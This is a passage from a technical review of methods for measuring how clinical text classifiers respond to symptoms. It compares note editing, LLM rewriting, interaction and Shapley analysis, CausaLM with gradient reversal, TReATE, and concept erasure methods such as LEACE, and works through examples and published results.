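In 2021, Van Aken and colleagues applied this kind of test to clinical notes, adapting CheckList, a general method of testing language software by changing its input and observing its output. They took 9,829 admission notes held out from training and made a full copy of the set for each value of a patient characteristic, so that in one copy, for example, every patient is female. In each note they changed a mention of the characteristic, added one, or left the text alone if the patient already belonged to the group. They made copies for three genders, four ethnic groups and every age from 18 to 89, plus one for patients over 90.

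They then averaged each diagnosis's predicted probability over each copy and compared the copies:

c_i = p_i − average of p over the other copies

Here p_i is the average probability in copy i. With two copies, one in which every patient has chest pain and one in which no patient does, c for the first copy would estimate CaCE.

Because every copy of the notes contains the same patients, even small differences in a model's predictions between copies are informative. One model gave a lower probability of urinary tract disorders when the notes were edited to make the patients male, which fits the anatomy. Editing also allows tests on groups that are rare in the data. The training notes included only seven transgender patients, far too few for a comparison of existing notes, while the edited copy had 9,829. However, a model trained on only seven such patients is largely extrapolating when it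 classifies the edited notes.

Van Aken and colleagues suggest testing negated symptoms in the same way, but symptoms are harder to edit than age or gender. Age and gender appear near the beginning of MIMIC-III notes in a fairly regular phrase, so a program can find and replace them. Chest pain can appear in the complaint, the history, the reason for an electrocardiogram and the discharge plan, in different words each time.

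### What each edit measures

In their instructions to a case-editing model, You and colleagues list six operations: negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken and replace. These operations shift the classifier's output differently because they test different things.

| Edit | Original | Edited text | What the shift measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Chest pain and cough | Cough | The effect of mentioning the pain, compared with silence |
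| Deny | Chest pain and cough | Cough, denies chest pain | The effect of having the pain, compared with a stated absence |
| Add | Cough | Chest pain and cough | The effect of the pain in a patient who did not report it |
| Weaken or intensify | Severe chest pain | Mild chest pain | The response to severity |
| Replace | Chest pain | Abdominal pain | The difference between two symptoms |

People most often confuse deletion with denial. Deleting a mention of chest pain leaves open whether the patient has it. Similarly, Liao and colleagues note that removing "no chest pain" from a prompt withholds a finding but doesn't assert that the patient has the pain.

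Suppose a classifier gives angina a probability of 0.30 when the patient reports chest pain, 0.15 when the note doesn't mention it and 0.08 when the patient denies it. Deletion then lowers the prediction by 0.15 and denial lowers it by 0.22. Both figures are correct, so a report should state which edit produced each one. Suppose another classifier gives the same probabilities, except that it ignores the word "denies" and gives 0.30 for the denial as well. Deletion would still lower its prediction by a sensible 0.15, so only the denial test would reveal the fault. The fault is serious because the classifier gives angina a higher probability when a patient denies chest pain than when the note doesn't mention it.

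*NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, reports 26 cases in which the system treated a denied symptom as evidence that the patient had it. When a patient denied coughing up blood, the system recorded coughing up blood. It matched a denial of pain to "pain insensitivity", an inability to feel pain.

Standard test questions may not expose such errors. *Counting Clues* (2025) compares three ways of scoring findings that a patient does not have: ignoring them, treating them as if they were present, and counting their absence in favour of diseases that rarely occur with them. All three gave nearly the same results on diagnosis questions from the MedQA exam collection, largely because those questions contain few negated findings. Investigators who want to test how a classifier handles denied symptoms therefore have to write denials into the texts.

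### What deletion does to the rest of the note

Deleting a symptom can produce a note unlike anything in the training data. If the investigator deletes the main complaint from an admission note, the patient seems to have come to hospital for no reason, and a phrase such as "it spreads to the left arm" may be left with nothing for "it" to refer to. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the odd text rather than the missing symptom, and the investigator can't tell which from the change in prediction alone.

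Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, removed words at random, without targeting symptoms, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. They compared the effects with those of typing errors and of replacing words with others that sound alike. Removal reduced performance the most. Even so, across all three kinds of change, performance either improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. The tasks were judging the emotion of tweets, sorting medical abstracts and answering questions about notes, so the figures don't transfer directly to diagnosis. But an investigator who deletes the sentence about chest pain can use the same idea as a control, by also deleting a sentence of similar length that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as one about the patient's job, and checking that the classifier's prediction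 barely changes.

Another option is to replace the finding with a placeholder. Liao and colleagues repeated part of their audit on 200 cases, writing "not specified" where they had previously hidden a finding. Their automatic screen counts combinations of findings that affect the diagnosis in suspicious ways. The count fell only from 2.38 to 2.17 per case for the model Qwen2.5-7B, but from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral-7B, so about nine in ten of BioMistral-7B's apparent faults depended on how the researchers had hidden the finding. Placeholders aren't neutral either, since clinicians rarely list what they did not ask about.

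Adding a symptom avoids gaps in the note, but the investigator has to decide how bad the symptom is, when it began and where to mention it. The investigator must also remove any existing denial so that the note doesn't contradict itself. You et al. tell their editing model to use insertion rarely and cautiously.

The investigator should also decide beforehand whether an added detail should affect the diagnosis. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) uses one test for irrelevant details, which should leave the diagnosis unchanged, and another for clinically relevant ones, which may rightly change it. If a test mixed the two, a high rate of changed diagnoses could mean either that irrelevant details easily sway the model or that it responds appropriately to relevant ones.

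Edits that change several things at once are hard to interpret. Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, trained classifiers on DDXPlus records converted to text. One classifier scored an F1 of 97.44% on ordinary test cases but 63.66% on 100 new cases written with a doctor's help. Some of the new cases included symptoms that the training texts lacked. But the new cases were also shorter, heavily paraphrased, and written in the third person as continuous paragraphs, so the result doesn't show that the added symptoms caused the drop.

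### Removing one clause at a time

In October 2026, Ahmed deleted clauses to examine individual predictions by the nine-billion-parameter model from the first section. That model scored 95.42%, against 98.75% for a simple word-count model. The 95.42% may be slightly too high, because Ahmed used the same test cases to choose which stage of training to keep. Ahmed did not test deletion on the linear word-count models, which need it less because their weights show directly how much each word or word pair contributes.

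Ahmed divided a narrative into clauses, removed one at a time while keeping the grammar intact, and recorded the new predictions.

| Narrative | Clause removed | Probability before | Probability after | Top disease after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Dry silvery scales peeling off | Above 99.99% | 0.12% | Impetigo (99.59%) |
| Psoriasis | Any of the other three | Above 99.99% | Almost unchanged | Psoriasis |
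| Arthritis | Painful swelling in the joints | 98.69% | 8.18% | Cervical spondylosis (39.01%) |
| Arthritis | Stiff neck | 98.69% | 98.02% | Arthritis |
| Arthritis | Weak muscles | 98.69% | 99.21% | Arthritis |
| Arthritis | Difficulty walking | 98.69% | 99.25% | Arthritis |
| Malaria | Any of the four | 99.98% | 99.96% to 99.99% | Malaria |
| Asthma | Any of the four | 100.00% | 100.00% | Asthma |

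It makes sense for psoriasis to lose support without the silvery scales, its most recognisable sign. But the remaining symptoms are an itchy red rash on the arms and cracked skin that sometimes bleeds, and Ahmed notes that a clinician would probably keep several possibilities open.

The disease summaries in Ahmed's appendix, adapted from the US government's MedlinePlus, give more reason to doubt the near-certainty about impetigo. They describe impetigo by its honey-coloured crusts and weeping blisters, and the shortened narrative mentions neither. Fungal infection, described as an itchy red rash with scaly, peeling or cracked skin, is a closer match, yet the classifier left only 0.29% for it and the 21 other remaining diseases together. Eczema, which many doctors would consider early for such a rash, isn't on the list of 24, so the classifier couldn't predict it.

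The shorter text alone is unlikely to explain the effect of removing the scales. Removing them cuts the narrative from 22 words to about 16, while the accounts in the dataset average 31 words and none has fewer than 12. But removing any of the other clauses also shortened the text, and those deletions changed almost nothing.

The arthritis narrative gives a less extreme result. Without the swollen joints, the classifier divided most of its probability between cervical spondylosis (wear in the neck) and a drug reaction (36.64%). The stiff neck makes spondylosis reasonable, but nothing in the narrative suggests a drug reaction. Deleting the muscle weakness or the difficulty walking slightly raised the probability of arthritis, so the classifier had been treating those symptoms as weak evidence for other diagnoses.

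These results all come from four narratives that Ahmed wrote for the test, with a separate clause for each symptom. Ahmed also decided which clauses were the defining ones, and no clinician reviewed those decisions. The results show that this classifier can depend almost entirely on one clause, but not how often it does so on its test set, let alone on hospital notes.

### Rewriting by a language model

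Symptoms in real notes usually share a clause with other details, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the case. The result is fluent, but the model may change more than it should. For example, when removing the chest pain from "crushing chest pain and breathlessness on the stairs, worried about his heart", it may also drop the breathlessness or the worry because they no longer seem to fit. If it drops the breathlessness, the change in the classifier's output mixes the effects of two symptoms, which is the confounding the edit was supposed to prevent.

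You and colleagues tell their editing model to leave the rest of the case unchanged. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues went further in June 2026 and checked every rewrite. They asked three language models to choose between migraine, sinusitis and influenza for 1,448 patient descriptions from Toker and colleagues' benchmark. Each model first proposed concepts that distinguished texts it had given different diagnoses. For every text, it then labelled which of the three diseases each concept supported, if any.

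The rewriting step takes one concept and one disease and asks the model to strengthen or remove the link between them. In one example, the model has to make sensitivity to light count less towards migraine, so "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The model then labels the new text, and the researchers accept it if it meets two conditions:

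- the label of the target concept has changed in the requested direction;
- the labels of at most ε other concepts have changed, where ε is 1 or 2.

If the rewrite fails, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. Accepted texts are edited again, so each original produces a chain of gradually changing cases.

The check catches gross errors, but it is loose for measuring the effect of a single symptom. In the headache example, the rewrite adds that the headache began this morning. When a headache started matters to a doctor, but none of the listed concepts covers it, so the check would miss the change. The tolerance is also generous for such short lists. Gemini 2 Flash, one of the three models, used four concepts: fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity. With ε = 2, two of the three symptoms that should stay fixed could change.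 Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues deliberately allow this because some symptoms naturally change together and because the team wants widely varied cases from which to draw a diagram of the model's reasoning. An investigator who wants to measure a direct effect should set ε to 0 and use a longer list.

The same model also writes the text, labels it and checks whether it passes. If it fails to detect that a text still implies sensitivity to light, it will make the same mistake when editing the text and when checking it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding human audits or a second model.

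Their results on diagnosis were mixed. The three models proposed nearly the same concepts, which matched the symptoms that Toker and colleagues had used to generate the descriptions, but the diagrams connected these concepts differently from model to model. To test a diagram, the researchers tried to predict a model's diagnosis from only the concepts with arrows leading directly to it. This worked 67% of the time for Gemini 2 Flash and gpt-oss-20b and 63% for Qwen3-14B, compared with 33% for guessing. Sets that left out at least one of those concepts averaged 61%, 59% and 56%, in the same order. The diagrams therefore capture some of how the models diagnose, but they leave at least a third of the diagnoses unpredicted, and these percentages don't show how far any one symptom shifts a prediction.

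A rewrite can change a model's answer through its style even if it leaves every symptom unchanged. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tests this on triage advice, using only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. On one task, more colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 78.5% to 67.1%. On another, an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%. These drops are as large as many effects a symptom test would try to detect.

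A simple precaution is to have the language model rewrite the case twice, once without the chest pain and once with all the symptoms left in place, and to compare the two rewrites. Both then share the language model's style. This doesn't protect against changes the language model makes only when it removes the pain, such as a calmer tone, so someone still has to read a sample of the pairs. Researchers can also score rewriting methods on cases where they know the true effect.

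### Edits that should change the diagnosis

The tests above don't require a correct diagnosis for the edited text. Another approach is to edit the case enough that a different disease becomes correct, then check whether the model gives the new diagnosis. In *MamaBench* (2026), experts write pairs of cases about mothers and children, making the smallest edit that changes the correct diagnosis. A model counts as fixated when it diagnoses the first case correctly and repeats that diagnosis for the second.

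Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs for *MedEinst*. They began with DDXPlus cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival had almost equal probabilities, and rewrote these cases as first-person accounts. A language model then replaced the findings that favoured the correct disease with findings typical of the rival. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three language models agreed that the edited case pointed to the rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

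The next table gives the results for three leading models of late 2025. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis* | Switched to the new one* | Chose something else* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |

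*As a share of the pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly.

After a correct first diagnosis, each of the three models switched to the new disease less than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptoms in more than 35% of its errors. They also conclude that more capable models hold on to a first impression more strongly. The comparison behind that claim is shaky because each model's rate covers only the original cases it diagnosed correctly, which differ between models.

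Like accuracy, the test doesn't detect a shift, however large, if the old disease still ranks first. Several findings change at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Newer models have replaced all three and may have quite different rates.

### When one symptom can stand in for another

In Ahmed's asthma narrative, the patient struggles to breathe, coughs constantly and brings up thick mucus. Removing any one of these symptoms left the prediction at 100.00%, but the classifier may still use some or all of them.

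Suppose a classifier gives heart disease a probability of 0.8 when a note mentions chest pain, breathlessness or both, and 0.2 when it mentions neither. Deleting either symptom from a note that mentions both leaves the prediction at 0.8, but deleting both lowers it to 0.2. The two symptoms are redundant for this classifier, so a test that deletes one at a time would measure an effect of zero for each.

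Redundancy also makes the result depend on which notes the investigator edits. In the previous section's example, 90 of the 100 notes with chest pain mentioned breathlessness, as did 30 of the 100 notes without it. Applied to those notes, this classifier gives

deleting chest pain where it is present: average fall of 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06

adding chest pain where it is absent: average rise of 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42

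CaCE over all 200 notes: (0.06 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.24

For the same classifier and symptom, deleting alone would give an effect one-seventh the size of the effect from adding alone. Estimating CaCE requires doing both and weighting each result by its share of the notes.

The most direct check for redundancy is to remove related symptoms together. The editing model of You and colleagues picks out groups of findings that jointly support a diagnosis. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) describes a broader version that removes one of six categories of information, such as the physical examination, from medical exam questions. Even removing a category may not be enough. When Sadi and colleagues deleted between half and all of the medical history sentences from their test cases, the F1 score of the classifier mentioned above fell only from 97.44%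 to 96.89%. The classifier may have made little use of the history, or the symptoms may have carried the same information. Finding out which would require removing the history from cases that also lack the symptoms.

Symptoms sometimes look redundant only because the effect of deleting them is measured in probability. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 0.20 and each of two symptoms multiplies its odds by 100. One symptom raises the probability to 0.962, and both raise it to 0.9996. Deleting one symptom from the full case then lowers the probability by less than 0.04, even though the classifier gives that symptom its full weight. Each deletion lowers the log-odds by the same 4.6, whether or not the other symptom is present. In the first example, where either symptom is enough, deleting one from a note with both changes neither the probability nor the log-odds.

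### Measuring interactions

An interaction is the part of a shift that belongs to a combination of symptoms and not to its members separately. Let v(T) be the model's output when the text contains only the symptoms in the set T. For chest pain (A) and breathlessness (B),

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

Liao and colleagues use the general form for any set S:

I(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

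where |S| is the number of findings in S. For three findings, the formula adds the output for all three, subtracts the outputs for the three pairs, adds those for the single findings and subtracts the output for none. Their v is the margin between a diagnosis and its closest rival, but the formula works for any output.

Shapley averaging is a way of dividing the total shift among the symptoms. It takes its name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for sharing the gains of cooperation. The investigator starts with a text that has none of the symptoms, adds them one by one and notes how much the output changes when each arrives. A symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two symptoms,

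Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A only) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B only)]

In the redundant case, chest pain contributes 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. Breathlessness also gets 0.3, and the two add up to the full 0.6. This avoids the misleading zeros from single deletions, but the average can hide how the classifier combines the symptoms. The table compares three classifiers:

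| | Either symptom is enough | Effects add up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chest pain only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Breathlessness only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both symptoms | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fall when chest pain is deleted from a note with both | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Shapley value of chest pain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three have the same Shapley values, yet their outputs for a patient who has only chest pain would be very different. The interaction between the symptoms distinguishes them, because it is negative when one symptom can substitute for the other and positive when both are needed.

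Testing every combination of n symptoms takes 2^n texts, so eight symptoms need 256 and twenty need more than a million. Investigators can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Alternatively, they can ignore interactions among more than three symptoms, which reduces the count to 93 texts for eight symptoms and 1,351 for twenty. Many of these texts are also unrealistic. Few real notes resemble a case reduced to one finding out of eight, yet Shapley averaging gives such texts as much influence as nearly complete ones.

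Still, testing only one finding at a time can miss important faults. Liao and colleagues compared the approaches on 500 DDXPlus cases with eight findings each, using the 11 combinations that their medical reviewers had judged to be invalid or shortcut-like:

| Largest combination tested | Texts per case | Share of interaction strength captured | Invalid combinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
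| Two findings | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Three findings | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The perfect scores in the last row were guaranteed, because the reviewers' sample came from the search that went up to three findings. The informative result is how much the smaller searches missed.

A large interaction can be appropriate because symptoms can overlap as evidence. Wheezing and a history of asthma do, so each should count for less when the other is present. The margin can also show an interaction even when the model simply adds up the evidence for each disease, because adding a symptom such as fever can change which disease is the closest rival.

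Liao and colleagues therefore followed up some suspicious combinations by removing all the related findings at once. In one model, descriptions of the skin interacted strongly with abdominal pain to support a diagnosis of inguinal hernia, a bulge of tissue in the groin, which makes no medical sense. But when the researchers removed every skin finding from a hernia case, the margin for hernia rose by 2.25 and the top diagnosis stayed the same. The model had combined the evidence oddly, but its diagnosis did not depend on the skin findings. In a case of lupus, an immune disease that often causes rashes, removing the skin findings lowered the margin by 7.50, as it should.

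## Making the model forget a symptom

Editing requires writing a believable version of each note without the chest pain. Feder and colleagues change the model instead of the notes. In their method, CausaLM, they train a second copy of the model whose internal representation of a note no longer shows whether the patient has the symptom, then compare the two models' predictions for the same notes. Romanus and colleagues later applied CausaLM to chest pain. The method can also test concepts that are too diffuse to edit out, such as a doctor's wordy style, but it requires labelled training texts and access to the model's internals.

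### The training procedure

This kind of text classifier has an encoder, which turns the note into lists of numbers, and a small final layer, which turns those numbers into disease probabilities. Feder and colleagues used BERT, a language model that represents each word or piece of a word by 768 numbers. Its developers had trained it on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another.

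To test chest pain while protecting breathlessness, an investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Copy the encoder and continue training the copy on BERT's two usual tasks, using the notes as text.
2. During the same training, attach a small classifier, called a head, that detects chest pain from the encoder's output. Train the head to succeed and the encoder to make it fail.
3. Attach another head that detects breathlessness, the control concept, and train both the head and the encoder to make it succeed.
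4. Train one disease classifier on the altered encoder and another on the original encoder, with the same notes and diagnoses.
5. Run both classifiers on the test notes and compare their predictions.

Step 2 uses gradient reversal to pursue its opposing aims. Training normally uses the gradient of the error to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A layer between the encoder and the chest pain head passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. As a result, the head's weights move to reduce the detection error, while the encoder's weights move to increase it.

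For n training texts, the encoder's weights change so as to reduce

L = (1/n) × sum over texts of [L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λ × L_tc]

- L_mlm is the error in filling in hidden words.
- L_nsp is the error in judging whether one sentence follows another.
- L_cc is the error in detecting the control concept, with one such term for each control.
- L_tc is the error in detecting the tested concept. The minus sign means that the total falls as this error rises.
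- λ sets how much forgetting counts relative to the other tasks. Feder and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout.

Other researchers had used gradient reversal while training a model for its main task. If chest pain helps with diagnosis, training the encoder to remove information about it then conflicts with training the encoder to predict disease. Feder and colleagues avoid this direct conflict by finishing the removal before the disease training starts. An investigator who does the same should keep the encoder fixed during the disease training, since further changes to its weights could restore the information about chest pain.

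### TReATE

The resulting estimate is called TReATE, short for textual representation-based average treatment effect. Write f(x) for the ordinary classifier's prediction and f*(x) for the prediction of the classifier built on the forgetting encoder. Feder and colleagues define

TReATE = sum over diseases of |average of f(x) − average of f*(x)|

but in their experiments they calculate

TReATE = average over texts of [sum over diseases of |f(x) − f*(x)|]

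This difference can change the value of TReATE. Suppose half of the notes mention chest pain, and the ordinary classifier gives angina a probability of 0.30 in those notes and 0.10 in the rest. A classifier that can't tell which notes mention chest pain would give 0.20 to every note. Both classifiers average 0.20, so angina adds nothing to TReATE under the definition, but it adds 0.10 under the experimental formula. This cancellation is likely in practice because both classifiers learn from the same diagnoses, so their average predictions will tend to be close to the share of patients who have each disease.

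The experimental formula is therefore more informative, but it has no direction and never gives a smaller value than the definition. It also counts every disagreement between two separately trained classifiers, including random ones unrelated to chest pain.

Neither version is on the same scale as CaCE. In the example, switching chest pain on or off changes the angina prediction by 0.20, while making the model forget chest pain moves the prediction only halfway, by 0.10. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that they compare a model that represents the concept with one that does not, instead of comparing two values of the concept. Here, averaging f(x) − f*(x) separately over notes with and without chest pain gives +0.10 and −0.10. Subtracting the second average from the first recovers the direction and the correct size of the effect, 0.20.

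### Tests against known effects

Feder and colleagues checked TReATE on texts for which they could make counterfactual versions. For adjectives, they used a program to delete every one from a set of reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table", and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from 42 templates, then swapped names and pronouns, so that a sentence about Sara going to the gym became one about Dan or Nia.

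They also varied how strongly the concept correlated with the correct label in the training data. The correlation was near zero in the balanced version. In the aggressive version, they removed or altered examples to raise it to 0.76 for adjectives and about 0.24 for gender and race.

| Concept | Data | True effect | TReATE | CONEXP | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | |
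| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

TReATE's estimate was within 0.04 of the true effect every time. That is a small error for adjectives, but in the balanced race data the estimate was more than three times the true effect.

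The comparison with CONEXP is not entirely fair, because the measures use different formulas. The true effect and TReATE both average the absolute changes in individual texts, while CONEXP takes the absolute difference between two group averages. If adjectives make good reviews look better and bad reviews look worse, those changes cancel in CONEXP but not in the other two measures. Some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.397 may therefore come from the formulas. The figure of 0.08 for race may also be a misprint, because it lies outside its printed confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.014.

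The close agreement for gender is also puzzling. Swapping gender compares two values of a concept, so, as in the angina example, forgetting gender should produce roughly half the true effect, or 0.043. The measured 0.125 must include something else, probably random differences between the two trained models, though the published results can't confirm this. This doubt doesn't apply to adjectives, because the edited reviews contain none, which is closer to what forgetting is meant to imitate.

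Null-space projection, the method in the last column, repeatedly trains a linear detector for the concept and deletes the direction in the representation that the detector uses. It protects no control concept, and Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be why it overestimated the effects so badly. However, its final classifier was also different, a logistic regression on a single summary vector, whereas their other classifiers used the vectors for all the words. Two such classifiers would give somewhat different predictions even if no concept had been erased.

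A direct test of the control task would run CausaLM with and without it and compare both estimates with the true effect. Feder and colleagues trained versions without the control task but report only how the errors changed during training. With the control task, the adjective detector's error rose higher and took longer to settle, while the word-prediction error behaved much the same. They also compared one control with two when estimating how a film-related topic affects the predicted sentiment of film reviews. The second control lowered the estimated effect (TReATE) from 0.207 to 0.190 in balanced data and left it almost unchanged, at 0.605 and 0.607, in aggressive data. They had no true effect to compare these estimates with.

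There is little evidence that control concepts help, particularly when the concepts are strongly linked. The researchers used gender and race as controls for each other, but they chose names at random for the balanced sentences, so gender and race were probably almost unrelated. Symptoms caused by the same disease often occur together, which makes them a harder case.

### Control concepts as an answer to co-occurring symptoms

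The classifier in the breathlessness example responds only to breathlessness, outputting 0.8 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent. Breathlessness appears in 90 of the 100 notes with chest pain and 30 of the 100 without. A detector could therefore identify chest pain fairly well from breathlessness alone, so training an encoder to defeat that detector may also remove information about breathlessness.

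Suppose it discards both symptoms completely. The best the new disease classifier can then do is predict the average, 0.56, for every note. The prediction falls by 0.24 in notes with breathlessness and rises by 0.36 in the others, for an average absolute change of 0.288. TReATE would therefore report a large effect for chest pain, which the original classifier doesn't use. The signed version gives the same misleading result as CONEXP, because the average change is +0.18 for notes with chest pain and −0.18 for notes without, a difference of 0.36.

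If breathlessness is a control concept and the encoder preserves it, the new classifier can still give 0.8 and 0.2. The predictions then don't change, and TReATE is correctly zero. The control head controls for breathlessness, as stratifying did for existing notes.

Protecting breathlessness doesn't remove every error, because the new classifier is free to rely on it more heavily. Suppose that the original classifier does use chest pain:

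prediction = 0.1 + 0.3 × chest pain + 0.4 × breathlessness

A new classifier trained without access to chest pain would give 0.725 to breathless patients and 0.1375 to the others, since these are the average predictions in the two groups. The gap between the groups grows from 0.4 to about 0.59 because breathlessness partly stands in for chest pain. The average absolute change is only 0.094, and the signed comparison gives 0.19 instead of the true 0.30. Making the signed comparison within each group recovers 0.30 in both.

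The choice of controls also depends on which effect the investigator wants to measure. Protecting breathlessness helps measure the direct effect of chest pain. Leaving it unprotected doesn't necessarily give the total effect, because the encoder may discard all information about breathlessness, including the part that comes from heart disease rather than the pain. Sometimes a control is impossible. For example, when a doctor's recommendation depends on the patient's depression, no encoder can preserve everything about the recommendation while removing all information about the depression.

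### Detectors that use the wrong symptom

A detector for chest pain can use breathlessness as a cue even when the note states clearly whether the patient had chest pain. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this kind of reliance can occur even when the concept's own features are cleanly separated from all others and are enough for perfect detection. A linear detector trained to leave the widest possible margin between notes with and without the concept will still use a correlated feature if that feature helps to separate the cases closest to the boundary.

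The consequences for null-space projection are easy to see in two dimensions. Let a represent chest pain and b breathlessness, each +1 if present and −1 if absent. A detector that relied only on chest pain would use the direction (1, 0), but suppose that training produces (0.8, 0.6). Deleting this direction turns the breathlessness coordinate into

b′ = b − 0.6 × (0.8a + 0.6b) = 0.64b − 0.48a

A breathless patient with chest pain now has a value of 0.16, while a breathless patient without it has 1.12. If a classifier uses only this coordinate, its output did not depend on chest pain before, but now it does. An investigator who sees the predictions change might conclude that the classifier was already using chest pain.

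Repeating the projection can do more harm, because each round usually deletes more of the representation. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the projection destroyed more useful information as the concept became more correlated with the main task, until the main classifier did no better than random guessing.

Adversarial methods, such as gradient reversal, can fail without such obvious damage. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier trained to predict a person's profession while an opposing detector is trained to predict gender. Two representations both allow perfect prediction of profession and hold the detector to 50% accuracy, but one of them still contains some gender information. Training favors that one because the gender information widens the margin between professions. On most of their datasets, adversarial removal left about as much of the concept as ordinary training did.

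Their analysis covers models that learn the main task and the forgetting together, so it doesn't transfer directly to CausaLM. But CausaLM also relies on a detector to identify what to remove, and that detector may be using breathlessness.

### Erasing a symptom with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training of detectors with a calculation. It relies on a theorem that no linear detector can beat a constant guess, on any of the usual measures of error, if and only if texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average representation. Making those two averages equal for chest pain is therefore enough to prevent any linear detector from finding it.

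Let x be the vector that represents a note and m the average vector over all notes. The formula is

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

The calculation subtracts the average vector from x and then applies W, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. P keeps only the part that varies with the symptom. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and subtracting the result from x removes that part from the original vector. Of all linear transformations that equalise the averages, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For one symptom that is present or absent, it removes a single direction.

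Researchers used two methods to erase information about each word's part of speech from BERT. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while null-space projection removed 360 and still left enough information for a detector to do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The layer where the information appeared to matter most also depended on the method. It was layer 6 with null-space projection and layer 11 with LEACE.

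Two methods can both stop every linear detector from finding a feature, yet affect the model very differently. The researchers erased information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured its error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The error was 0.69 both before any change and after erasing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that does more damage to other features. Using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

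LEACE can also be used without refitting the final classifier, which avoids a new classifier making up for the missing symptom. In an experiment on short biographies, erasing gender reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158.

LEACE guarantees only that linear detectors can't find the symptom, and only in the data used to calculate the formula. A neural network may still detect it, and so may a classifier's later layers if the investigator erases it in an early layer. Toker and colleagues tried LEACE, among other methods, on their disease texts.

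### Damage to one symptom or a trace of the other

Co-occurring symptoms are a problem even for exact erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two yes-or-no labels are associated, making one undetectable to linear detectors either destroys the linear signal of the other or leaves a trace of the erased label within groups that have the same value of the other.

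Suppose the representation contains a number that is 1 for breathless patients and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.9 in notes with chest pain and 0.3 in notes without, so it carries information about chest pain, and erasure has to make the averages equal. Deleting the number would do this, but would also remove the information about breathlessness. Subtracting 0.6 from it in every note with chest pain would make both averages 0.3. But a breathless patient with chest pain would then have 0.4 and a breathless patient without it would have 1, so anyone who knows that both are breathless could tell which one has chest pain.

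The same conflict arises with any method that achieves perfect forgetting, linear or not. If the altered representation is unrelated to chest pain but still contains information about breathlessness, it has to contain some information about chest pain among equally breathless patients. CausaLM's control heads can't avoid this. The more fully the encoder satisfies both the forgetting task and the control task, the more of this information its representation has to contain, and a disease classifier trained on that representation may use it.

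He and colleagues observed both kinds of harm in chest X-rays. They tested the label for chest tubes, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs, and wanted to preserve the label for the condition. Collapsed lungs appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After LEACE erased the tube label, linear detection of collapsed lungs dropped from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet a detector given the diagnosis could still find the tube, scoring 0.771 within diagnosis groups, down from 0.870 before erasure.

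A neural network's detection of collapsed lungs fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information remained, but in a form that linear detectors could not use. The measured damage therefore depends partly on the type of classifier tested.

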